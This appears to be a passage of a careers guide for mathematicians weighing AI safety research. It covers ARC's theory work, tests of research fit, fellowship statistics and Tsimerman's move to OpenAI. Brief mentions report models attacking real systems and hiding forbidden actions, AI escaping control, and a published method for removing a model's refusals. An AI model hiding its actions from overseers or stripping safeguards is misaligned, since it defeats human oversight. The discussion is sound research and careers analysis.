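The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to estimate such rare failures by analysing the network itself, without waiting for one to happen. Its main result so far is an algorithm that calculates the average output of a network over random inputs. The usual method is to run many inputs through the network and take the average. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, show how to do it without running any. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple kind of neural network.)

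For example, suppose a single unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Running 10,000 random inputs through it would give roughly the same answer, with a typical error of 0.006, but would take far more computation.

In a whole network, each layer's output is the next layer's input and no longer follows a bell curve. The algorithm therefore describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer and the network's weights, ignoring cumulants above some chosen order K. The resulting mean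 squared error is small in wide networks, since it shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width.

Wu and colleagues proved that, when high accuracy is needed, the best version of the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of about n. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with random weights and a certain class of units. In experiments on networks of width 256, the algorithm was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two middle layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, it became less efficient than sampling once K reached 4. It did especially well on rare events. Using the computing needed for about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent, whereas that many samples would usually include no such event.

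All these networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing. A trained network has structure that the algorithm doesn't take into account, and Wu and colleagues have no guarantee for that case. When they used the method to train one small network to copy another, it worked slightly less well than ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since set up a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. According to *ARC's research agenda*, an unsigned essay by a mathematician moving into AI safety, the prizes total at least $100,000 and the networks have eight layers, about the depth at which ARC's own method ran into trouble. The essayist, whom ARC had turned down for a fellowship, thinks the mathematics is genuine and worth doing but the benefit to safety is still only promised. The essay also points out that a better way to train networks could make AI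 more capable.

ARC directly hires people to do this work. In its job advertisement *Researcher (expression of interest)*, it offered visits of one to three months, expected to hire about half of the visitors full-time, and listed most salaries as between $150,000 and $400,000.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays for mathematics at universities and small organisations. It is funding 15 exploratory projects with up to £500,000 each, according to ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*. One tries to state the problem of eliciting latent knowledge formally, and another concerns verifying safety at the hardware level. Both are still running and have yet to show a result comparable to ARC's. ARIA also runs a larger programme, Safeguarded AI, which aims for AI systems with numerical guarantees. Part of its money goes to long-term theory and the tools that theory needs, and part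 to teams that apply existing methods to practical problems, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*.

The Iliad Intensive is a month-long, full-time course on AI safety theory for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. It trains people for research posts and is not a research group, so it shouldn't be judged by whether it produces theorems. AI companies also recruit mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, who joined OpenAI.

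### Is alignment a mathematics problem?

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some people, including MIRI in 2013, have called it a mathematics problem. The better argument for this view is that mathematics can reveal things that experiments might miss. In the coin problem, a short calculation shows that a harmless-looking choice of scale can change the agent's goal, which someone who tried only one scale would not have discovered. Another argument is that a neural network is itself a mathematical object, a very long formula computed by arithmetic. This argument is weaker because hurricanes also obey known equations, and forecasters still need observations.

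Proof could also provide a guarantee that no number of tests can, because a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building AI that provably meets requirements set by people, and argue that this is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Taken literally, this claim leaves open whether other methods might work without a guarantee.

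*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety guarantee into three parts. A world model predicts what the AI's actions will do, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI's actions meet the specification if the world model is right. Engineers may be able to write all three for a program that controls a small machine, but an assistant that gives people advice would need a specification that defines harm and a world model that predicts how people react.

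A proof that a system meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. Levine imagines a tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians and gives them a correct proof of a weaker result than they wanted. Similarly, a company might want its recommendation system to benefit users, but leave "benefit" undefined and measure the time they spend on the site. Proving that the system maximises this time would not make anyone safer.

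*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) applies learning theory to part of this problem. The standard theory concerns how many examples a learner must see before it will probably do well on new ones. The paper extends this from examples to requirements. It assumes that nobody can write down everything people want from an AI, but that they can write down some imperfect requirements, each with its own test and pass mark. It then considers how many requirements the AI must learn to meet before it will probably meet the rest. A guarantee is possible, but it depends on how well the whole family of requirements represents what people want. According to the paper, the method "does not eliminate the need to specify meaningful requirements".

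Many people therefore think the hard part is conceptual, because someone has to turn a vague worry into a definition before a mathematician can prove anything about it. According to *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a proposal on the funding website Manifund, theoretical safety research is limited more by a lack of good definitions and conjectures than by an inability to prove the conjectures. AI systems that prove theorems will make that imbalance worse. Interpretability also lacks agreed definitions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the subject, leaves open what it means to understand a network, and whether researchers should expect one correct explanation of a behaviour or accept several.

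Even ARC, whose work is as mathematical as any in the field, has this difficulty. Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the kind of estimate it wants. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC also hopes to detect when a model produces a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, but according to Winer, nobody has turned this into a well-defined conjecture and no one at ARC seems able to explain how it would work. ARC has also spent little time recently on what its methods should align an AI to, which Winer calls the most neglected part of the agenda.

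Mathematicians may still be the right people for the job, because making definitions is part of mathematics. Alan Turing turned the vague notion of a mechanical procedure into a precise one, and Claude Shannon did the same for information. But defining a concept is a different skill from solving problems that someone else has stated. An Olympiad contestant knows that each problem has an answer and that the definitions are sound. In a new subject the definitions may be wrong, and a proof won't reveal it, because a theorem about the wrong concept can still be true. Muehlhauser developed a similar worry about MIRI's workshops. Strong mathematicians may be better than most people at spotting hidden assumptions, but they still need experiments, or colleagues who run them, to find out whether a definition fits real systems.

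Other problems are clear but may be too hard. Programs are so varied that few useful statements hold for all of them. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the code in a reasonable time beyond what the program does. If so, no practical method can explain every possible neural network from its weights. ARC proposes to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms. That may work, but Winer concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of adding known structure to its estimates.

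Two AI companies have recently shifted their interpretability research away from explaining networks completely, which also bears on whether full explanation is practical. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for complete understanding by breaking networks down into parts that people can interpret. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had turned mainly to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction. One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable check. Another is that some models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025)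 had reported a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

This is bad news for ARC in particular, because its plan also requires explanations of how trained networks work. Outsiders should probably lower their estimate of ARC's chances now that two of the best-equipped teams no longer make full explanation their main goal. But neither team showed that such explanations are impossible, and Anthropic's reasons have a lot to do with urgent problems in models that people already use, which a small theoretical group can leave to others. The change has little bearing on work on cooperation between programs or the theory of learning, which doesn't depend on a complete account of a large network. It matters most to mathematicians who hoped to join a company's interpretability team, since they should now expect to spend more time on experiments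 and monitoring tools.

Paul Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director, makes the case for theory in *Returning to ARC*. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent. Humanity would then have months or years to find an alternative in chaotic conditions, so it would help to have done the thinking beforehand. ARC's plan assumes that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the computation, which he gives less than an even chance.

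Christiano, who runs the project, guesses that ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a good chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. The essayist reports that David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until early 2025, thinks the whole plan has close to zero chance of succeeding.

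For a mathematician with the right talent, even a small chance of such an important result may justify the attempt, especially if it will be clear within a year whether ARC's approach is promising. But Christiano also accepts one of the main arguments against joining a project like ARC, which is that existing methods may well be good enough in principle, and people may still lose control of AI by applying those methods badly. In that case, careful experimenters and engineers would do more good than another theorist.

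## Testing one's fit for technical research

The easiest way to find out whether one can do technical research is to do a little of it. It makes sense to start with short tests, such as a few evenings on a course, and to go on to longer ones, such as a doctorate that takes years, only after doing well. The table gives a reasonable order, with stopping points that are rules of thumb, not research findings.

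| Test | Cost | Good result | Reason to stop or change direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short course | Some weeks of evenings, often free | The person finishes the exercises and wants more | They have learned the basics and still dislike the work |
| Small replication, or an attempt at an open problem | 20 to 200 hours | They get the published result, or can explain why they don't | The time runs out and they don't know what went wrong |
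| Part-time supervised project | Some hours a week for a few months | They finish something, and the supervisor would take them on again | The supervisor still has to supply every next step |
| Fellowship | About three months full-time, usually paid | Their own ideas change the project, and someone wants to employ them | The mentor advises against research and another researcher agrees |
| Job or doctorate | A year or two before the result is clear | They find good questions without help | They are no more independent than when they began |

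### The tests in practice

As a first step, 80,000 Hours recommends learning Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability, followed by introductions to deep learning and AI safety. A mathematics graduate can skip most of this and start with the programming. The exercises matter more than the reading, because it is easy to follow an argument without being able to produce one. A miserable first week is only weak evidence of poor fit, since people often start to enjoy a subject only once they are good at it.

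Replicating a paper means building the system it describes and checking whether the result is the same. The refusal experiment by Arditi and colleagues would suit a beginner, because the mathematics is easy but the code has to work on a real model. 80,000 Hours advises people to put their code online, where employers can see it, and to ask for feedback on their choice of paper before spending more than about 100 hours on it.

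For theory, 80,000 Hours suggests spending 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic and another 10 to 100 hours trying to have new ideas about it. A good result might be a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge, or a counterexample to someone else's proposal. The person then needs to show it to a researcher, because a theorist can be wrong for months without noticing, while an experimenter whose code is wrong usually gets a strange number eventually.

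Replicating a paper tests only some of the skills a researcher needs. Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* distinguishes four: software engineering, turning a research idea into a working model, choosing research directions, and theory. Good software engineers can usually learn to build models. Choosing directions and doing theory take much longer to learn, normally alongside experienced researchers. A successful replication is therefore evidence that someone could carry out other people's projects, but only weak evidence that they could choose good directions themselves. Someone who fails at a replication may still be suited to theory.

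Part-time projects add another person's judgement. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* ranks SPAR, a programme that matches newcomers with supervisors, one stage below MATS and the fellowships at AI companies, though its author calls the ranking partly impressionistic and used a language model to fill it in. SPAR accepted about 18 per cent of applicants in one recent round, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), one applicant's account. Supervisors are scarce, so someone who can't get a place may have to settle for an hour of comments from a doctoral student.

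General encouragement from a supervisor is weak evidence of fit, because most people are polite. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith (2022) advises newcomers to ask researchers directly whether they are on track to do good technical work, and to make it easy for the researchers to say no. One way is for newcomers to explain how much it would help them to switch early to something they are better at.

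A fellowship takes more time but usually costs little money. MATS offers fellows on its 12-week programme from January to April 2027 a stipend of $6,400 a month, as well as housing, meals and a computing budget. Fellows who do well can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and roughly 80 per cent of applicants succeed, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Being turned down is therefore a serious warning, though getting an extension is only mildly encouraging.

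80,000 Hours thinks the best test for many people is an ordinary job as a machine-learning engineer outside safety. It pays a salary and leads to other careers if they turn out not to like research. A doctorate takes four to six years and often involves long periods alone with little feedback, which some people love and others find unbearable. It mainly suits those who want to lead research, since the vast majority of research leads have one. However, in April 2022 Rogers-Smith could name ten people without doctorates who were doing a lead's work and clearly deserved funding. A year as a research assistant tests many of the same abilities in a fraction of the time.

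### How far to trust one result

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten people who consider technical research are strong fits, meaning they would do it well. Suppose also that 70 per cent of strong fits pass a certain test, as do 15 per cent of everyone else.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are strong fits for technical research. On a test of fit, 70 of those 100 pass, as do 135 of the other 900. Strong fits therefore make up 34 per cent of the 205 people who pass. If those 205 take a second, independent test with the same pass rates, about 49 strong fits and 20 others pass again, so strong fits make up 71 per cent of those who pass both. Of the 795 people who fail the first test, only 30, or about 4 per cent, are strong fits.

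| Results so far | Chance of a strong fit |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One pass | 34% |
| Two passes | 71% |
| One pass, one failure | 15% |
| One failure | 4% |
| Two failures | 1% |

A single pass therefore justifies another test but not a doctorate, because two out of three people who pass once are not strong fits. A single failure is fairly strong evidence against fit, though a person who fails and then passes is slightly more likely to be a strong fit than someone who has never tried. Someone who has already published good research in a neighbouring subject might start with a higher chance of being a strong fit, such as 30 per cent. One pass would raise that to 67 per cent, and one failure would lower it to 13 per cent, still above the average beginner's chance.

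The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that among strong fits, those who passed the first test are no more likely than the rest to pass the second, and likewise among everyone else. Two replications done with the same helpful friend are not independent, since the friend's help may explain both passes. A replication followed by a project under a stranger is closer to independent.

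### The published thresholds and AI coding tools

Employers have occasionally said what they regard as a pass. 80,000 Hours collected several of these statements:

- Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview research engineers who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared its interests.
- A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.
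- For theory, 80,000 Hours' own test is whether someone could have entered one of the ten best doctoral programmes in mathematics or theoretical computer science, if they had spent their undergraduate years preparing for it.
- For research leads, the test is whether someone could enter one of the twenty best doctoral programmes in machine learning. That probably requires a workshop paper as first author and a paper at a major conference as third author.

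Most of these thresholds are at least four years old. Rogers-Smith listed DeepMind's threshold and both doctoral ones in 2022, when few people could get a language model to write much useful code. 80,000 Hours still listed them in August 2026.

The number of hours used as the threshold for replications is probably out of date. An AI agent can now write much of the code, so many people who could not have finished a replication in 2022 can finish one today. Suppose that with an agent's help 90 per cent of strong fits pass, but so do 60 per cent of other people. A pass would then raise the chance that someone is a strong fit from 10 per cent to only 14 per cent, while a failure would lower it to 3 per cent. Failing would still be useful evidence of a poor fit, but passing would be much weaker evidence of a strong fit than it used to be. The Anthropic manager's threshold has the same weakness.

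People can make the test more informative by doing the reasoning themselves instead of leaving it to the agent. They might write down what they expect a change to the experiment to do before they run it. They might also replicate a paper whose code isn't public, work out why their first result differs from the published one, and explain the reason to a researcher who asks hard questions. Employers seem to care about this kind of independence. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, reports that organisations select for people who can contribute without much supervision, and that recent progress in AI has moved demand towards senior researchers.

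AI tools undermine the threshold for theorists less, since it concerns what a person could have done before such tools existed. But hardly anyone can tell on their own whether they meet it. A lecturer who has helped to select doctoral students can judge this better than the student. The threshold also leaves out much of what theorists need. When the Alignment Research Center was hiring in about 2023, it had four tests of fit, two of which someone with a brilliant degree could fail: creativity, experience of proving theorems or similar work, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and having thought a lot about alignment.

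### What a fellowship rejection means

Fellowships have become very hard to get into. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rate at many fellowships below 3 per cent. Rates from different programmes may not be comparable, since the 2025 MATS rate rises to about 7 per cent if only applicants who completed every stage are counted.

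MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the fullest account of a single application round, the one for summer 2026. It is part of a set of unsigned, apparently internal analyses from May 2026.

| Stage | Everyone | Applicants who chose theory |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 687 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 229 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 126 (5.7%) | 36 (5.2%) |

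Applicants to MATS could choose several tracks, so some who chose theory may have received offers for other work. Almost two-thirds of applicants left the process before mentors reviewed them, mostly because of scores that a language model gave their materials. Another 63 people, whom mentors had ranked, ended up on the waiting list. MATS rejects people whom a mentor wanted as well as people whose CV scored badly.

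A rejection from a programme like this is weak evidence of poor fit, even if the programme chooses well. Suppose one applicant in ten is a strong fit, and the programme accepts 15 per cent of strong fits and 3 per cent of the others, or 4.2 per cent of all applicants. Getting in raises the chance that an applicant is a strong fit from 10 to 36 per cent. A rejection lowers it only to 8.9 per cent, because 85 per cent of strong fits are rejected too.

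Five rejections would lower the chance that an applicant is a strong fit to 5.4 per cent if the programmes decided independently, though 44 per cent of strong fits would still fail at all five. The decisions aren't independent, because the applicant sends every programme the same CV and often the same references. If one programme marks the applicant down for having no publication, the others probably will too. yeedrag spent 22 hours on the MATS application and recommends reusing its polished answers elsewhere, which is sensible but makes the decisions even more alike. If all five depended entirely on the same weakness, the last four rejections would add no information and the chance would stay at 8.9 per cent. The true figure is somewhere between the two, because programmes differ in what they look for and some rejections are mistakes, as one of yeedrag's was.

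Applying again gives new evidence if the applicant has changed something first, by finishing a project or finding a supervisor who can write a detailed reference. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. They did better than first-time applicants, mostly because a larger share of them got through the early stages. That may be because they had improved, or because those who came close the first time were more likely to try again.

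Those who get in usually stay in the field. MATS reports that of 446 alumni, about 80 per cent now work directly in AI safety or security and around 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's first group of fellows joined the company full-time, and over 80 per cent produced papers. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni of several programmes, suggests that the share working in AI safety is similar across the field as a whole. But it relies on LinkedIn, where people may be less likely to mention a fellowship that led nowhere, and on its author's subjective judgement of who worked in AI safety.

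"Working in AI safety" can also mean different things. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78 per cent of the 72 alumni who replied were working on alignment, but that included 29 per cent who were doing research independently. Some of them may have turned down jobs and others may not have found one. More than half of the alumni didn't reply. An applicant can't tell from any of these figures what the fellowship itself would do for them, because programmes choose people who were likely to succeed anyway.

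### What predicts performance

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well employers can predict job performance. They usually report the correlation between people's scores on a selection method and later ratings of their work, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-analysed this research in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and found that earlier reviewers had overestimated most of these correlations.

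The error came from a correction for missing data. Employers see only the performance of the people they hire. If they hired those people for their high test scores, the scores will be close together, and the correlation between scores and performance will be lower than it would be among all applicants. Reviewers were right to adjust for this, but they took the size of the adjustment from the few studies in which employers had tested applicants and applied it to all the others. In about 80 per cent of studies, researchers had tested existing staff, whom the employer had chosen in other ways, so little adjustment was needed.

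*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the old and new figures. In nine out of ten settings, the correlation should exceed the value in the last column.

| Method | Old estimate | New estimate | Exceeded in nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview, with planned questions | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
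| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Even the best of these methods is often wrong. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.42 means that about 64 per cent of people with above-average scores also perform above average, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Combining several methods works better, and a combination of six reached a correlation of 0.61. That is a good reason to take several different kinds of test rather than repeat the same kind.

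A replication is a work sample, and methods tied to a particular job generally did better than tests of broad traits. In the table, work samples are only slightly ahead of tests of mental ability. Their lead looks larger beside a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, which put the figure for mental ability at 0.23. People also learn from trying the work.

These results come from ordinary jobs, where a supervisor typically judges performance, and nobody knows how well they carry over to safety research. Mental ability may matter more for a beginner with years of learning ahead, since it has long been a strong predictor of success in training, though Sackett and colleagues haven't re-examined that evidence. A two-hour test measures what someone can do when trying their hardest, but research depends more on what they do unsupervised over many months, so a long project can reveal things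 the test can't.

The closest thing to evidence about safety research itself comes from MATS, which for years gave applicants a timed programming test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admissions and with mentors' later ratings in three groups of fellows. When one applicant who got in and one who didn't were paired at random, the one who got in had the higher score 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among those who got in, the correlations between score and rating were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, all close to zero.

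MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight. That may be right, but the result doesn't show that programming is unimportant. Mentors rated only the small minority who got in, and a person with a low score probably got in only if they were outstanding in some other way. Among such people the correlation could vanish even if programming helps everyone. This is the missing-data problem again, and here a correction would make sense. Critics of Sackett and colleagues have argued that the problem can also be serious in studies of existing staff. Sackett and colleagues reply that this happens only if the employer took no more than about one applicant in ten and chose them by something very similar to the test. MATS certainly meets the first condition. Each comparison also included only 57 to 71 fellows, so a correlation of 0.2 in either direction could easily be chance.

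Whole applications are somewhat better predictors. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application features explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three groups. The accompanying text gives the figure as under 25 per cent, which doesn't match two of the three results. The larger figures may still overstate how well applications predict ratings, because with so few fellows and at least seven features, even meaningless data would seem to explain over 10 per cent. A summary by MATS (2026) adds that mentors' ratings of different qualities rise and fall together, so they may largely measure one overall impression. Average ratings also hardly changed over four successive groups, even though MATS partly centralised its selection process during that time.

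Mathematics plays a small part in this process. On the empirical research track, it counts for 7 per cent of the total score, because it makes up 20 per cent of the technical skill score, which is 35 per cent of the total. Research skills count for half of the total. Mentors in interpretability give mathematics more weight, and those who work on controlling AI systems care more about software engineering.

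Olympiad results are a better guide to research in pure mathematics. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020), the published version of a 2018 study, compares the scores of all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000 with their doctorates, publications and citations up to 2015, allowing for country and year. Each extra point went with 4.3 per cent more citations, compared with 4.5 per cent in the 2018 version. Points on the harder problems predicted more than points on the easier ones.

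High scorers' advantage was largest for the highest honours. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. But only about ten people in the sample won the medal, so the true multiple could be quite different.

Opportunity mattered as well as talent. Participants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. A high score may also help people get into better universities or give them confidence, but Agarwal and Gaule could not test this directly. They stress that people can become successful mathematicians without doing well in such contests. Only 22 per cent of the participants went on to a doctorate in mathematics, and the study didn't measure what the others achieved in other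 fields, including AI safety. A good Olympiad result is a reason to start the earlier calculation above 10 per cent, especially for theory, but the tests are worth doing with or without one.

### Ruling oneself out, and carrying on too long

Nobody knows how many able people never try, because they don't appear in any programme's data. SIAI was already worried about them in 2009, and Rogers-Smith lists the thresholds partly because very capable people are sometimes insecure about their ability and misjudge how good they could become. The clearest sign that someone is underestimating themselves is that their plans don't match their results. For example, they reproduce a paper without much trouble and their supervisor offers them another project, but they still don't apply for anything because they know a few people who are cleverer. Another sign is that their only evidence against their ability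 is feelings and fellowship rejections.

*Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* recommends looking at past fellows, since an applicant who resembles them probably has a much better chance than the average of 3.5 per cent. The fellowship's general form takes about an hour and each choice of mentor another 15 to 90 minutes, which is little time for someone who has already passed one or two tests of their fit for research.

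People who are badly suited to research can easily persist too long, because most applications in the field fail and they can plausibly blame each rejection on bad luck. They may take course after course without finishing anything of their own, or send out the same application every season. Their projects tend to stop when supervision ends, and their supervisors say kind things about them but don't offer to work with them again.

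More applications won't settle the matter for them, because almost everyone fails, so failing is only weak evidence of a poor fit. They need a test that most strong fits would pass, such as a modest replication or a part-time project, with a time limit they write down before starting. If it goes badly, they can try once more with a different supervisor or a different kind of research, since someone who is unhappy doing experiments may turn out to be good at theory. On the figures used earlier, someone who fails twice at the same kind of work has about a one in seventy chance of being a strong fit for it.

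## Choosing technical work that does not add to the risk

Someone who does well on tests of technical ability could also help make AI more capable. A mathematician who understands why training produces one solution rather than another may see how to train a model more cheaply. An engineer who can build a reliable safety test can build most other things an AI company needs. The people best able to reduce the risk are therefore among those best able to increase it, and they could do either in a job with "safety" in its title.

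Safety research can speed up AI development. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on people's judgements of which of two attempts was better, because they wanted a way to teach goals that nobody could write down as a formula. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model over a hundred times larger. It then used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success drew a great deal of money into AI. Defenders of the method say that companies would soon have found something similar, and that it also made models better behaved.

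Other safety results can help people who want to misuse AI. Anyone who can download a model can use the formula from Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiment to stop it refusing harmful requests. A poor safety test can also do harm if it leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

The harm done by speeding up AI depends on how much people would have reduced the risk in the time lost. Suppose that each extra year before very powerful AI arrives lets researchers and governments lower the risk by one percentage point. A result that lowers the risk by 0.01 points then does more harm than good if it brings powerful AI forward by more than about four days. The 0.4-point reduction that Christiano thinks the Alignment Research Center might achieve would offset nearly five months. One point a year is only a guess, and extra time may be worth more later, when researchers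 have more dangerous models to study. Still, most theorems about AI probably don't bring powerful AI forward by even a day, whereas a much cheaper way to train large models might bring it forward by months.

### Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026, partly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which connects arithmetic with geometry. At a press conference afterwards, he announced he was going to San Francisco to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

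He had been worried about AI for some time. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five categories, which they say cover every possible case. In some of their scenarios people use AI to kill, and in others AI escapes human control. Many people who hear that AI could cause extinction ask how, and Critch and Tsimerman wanted to give them concrete answers. They hoped this would build public support for prevention, because large institutions often can't act without it.

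According to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Tsimerman left mathematics both because of the danger of AI and because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He most loves solving a hard problem before anyone else does, and he isn't sure the work would mean enough to him if machines always solved the problems first.

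The second reason means he gives up less by moving to OpenAI, but it has no bearing on how much good he can do there. Someone who thinks their own kind of research has two years left gives up little by leaving it, compared with a mathematician who expects to do valuable research for another twenty. Mathematicians who don't share his forecast shouldn't copy his decision.

Tsimerman told the *Toronto Star* that a machine-learning lab was the best place for him to work on safety, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. He thinks mathematicians can help explain how systems of many AI agents behave and prove that they won't act in unintended ways. Gowers reports that Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow down AI would probably do far more to reduce the risk, especially in the short term, but believes that the problem needs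 "all hands on deck". Days after announcing his move to a company, Tsimerman also welcomed an open letter in which employees of leading AI companies called for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development.

The move drew harsh criticism, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared it to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. A gift for number theory may indeed not carry over to a subject whose main concepts still lack definitions. Tsimerman answers that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are used to working on things they don't yet understand. Others pointed out that OpenAI can pay far more than a university, which is true but doesn't show whether the work is useful.

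In September Tsimerman announced that he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) and would be its scientific director. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with the people who develop the most advanced models. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, provided the first $10 million. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes the institute as independent of any company or larger institution, with its first full semester due to start in January 2027. Tsimerman has tried two routes within three months. The second is open to mathematicians who don't want to work for an AI company, and it is easier to reverse because a professor can spend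 a semester there and go home.

Tsimerman's message to young mathematicians is mostly a warning. He has stopped taking graduate students, because a student who begins a conventional project now may be training for a career that won't exist. He told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't know what to do with a mathematics student "who's not very AI motivated". A student who accepts his forecast has good reason to learn about AI, but not necessarily to join an AI company. Tsimerman could take leave from a professorship, while a new graduate has no such post to return to. Theories of Everything, a podcast that interviewed him ten days after the medal, described his departure from academia as temporary.

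Gowers, who is on MAISI's scientific advisory panel, points out that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average. Raising it by the same amount would cause as many deaths on average. Nobody can measure so small a change, so mathematicians might never find out whether their work had raised or lowered the risk.

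### Mathematicians who have not thought about the risk

Also in July 2026, another mathematician posted an appeal on an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The author's colleagues were distressed because amateurs were getting proofs of important theorems by asking AI for them, and some felt that their life's work no longer mattered. The year before, these colleagues had met the author's arguments about extinction with incredulous stares. Now they also asked what they should do, and the author had no good answer. People who had led research groups for decades were leaving for OpenAI without having thought seriously about extinction, and the author expected many more to follow.

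The author's main aim was to persuade such people not to go. Turning them into safety researchers was a more ambitious and much harder goal. It does seem harder, because a mathematician can turn down a job after one good conversation, but needs a suitable problem and months of learning to contribute to safety. The author had talked to friends and colleagues, and about 20 of them had come to put the chance of catastrophe above 5 per cent. That is encouraging, but these people already trusted the author, and changing an estimate is not the same as turning down a job. The author also doubted that the approach would work on strangers.

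One reader replied that people find it harder to act on advice about what not to do, so mathematicians would need something to do instead. Another suggested that mathematics is poor preparation for this kind of danger. A failed attempt at a proof leaves the conjecture as it was, so mathematicians are used to problems that they can't make worse. They may therefore assume that any clever person who works on AI will help at least a little.

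Dissuading a mathematician from joining an AI company does little good if the company then hires someone almost as able. Whether joining is reasonable also depends on what the main danger is. A reader pointed out that it looks more reasonable to people who mostly fear that criminals or hostile governments will misuse AI, since they may trust the company to keep its models away from them. Joining is much harder to defend if the main danger is that companies will build something they can't control, because it helps them build it sooner.

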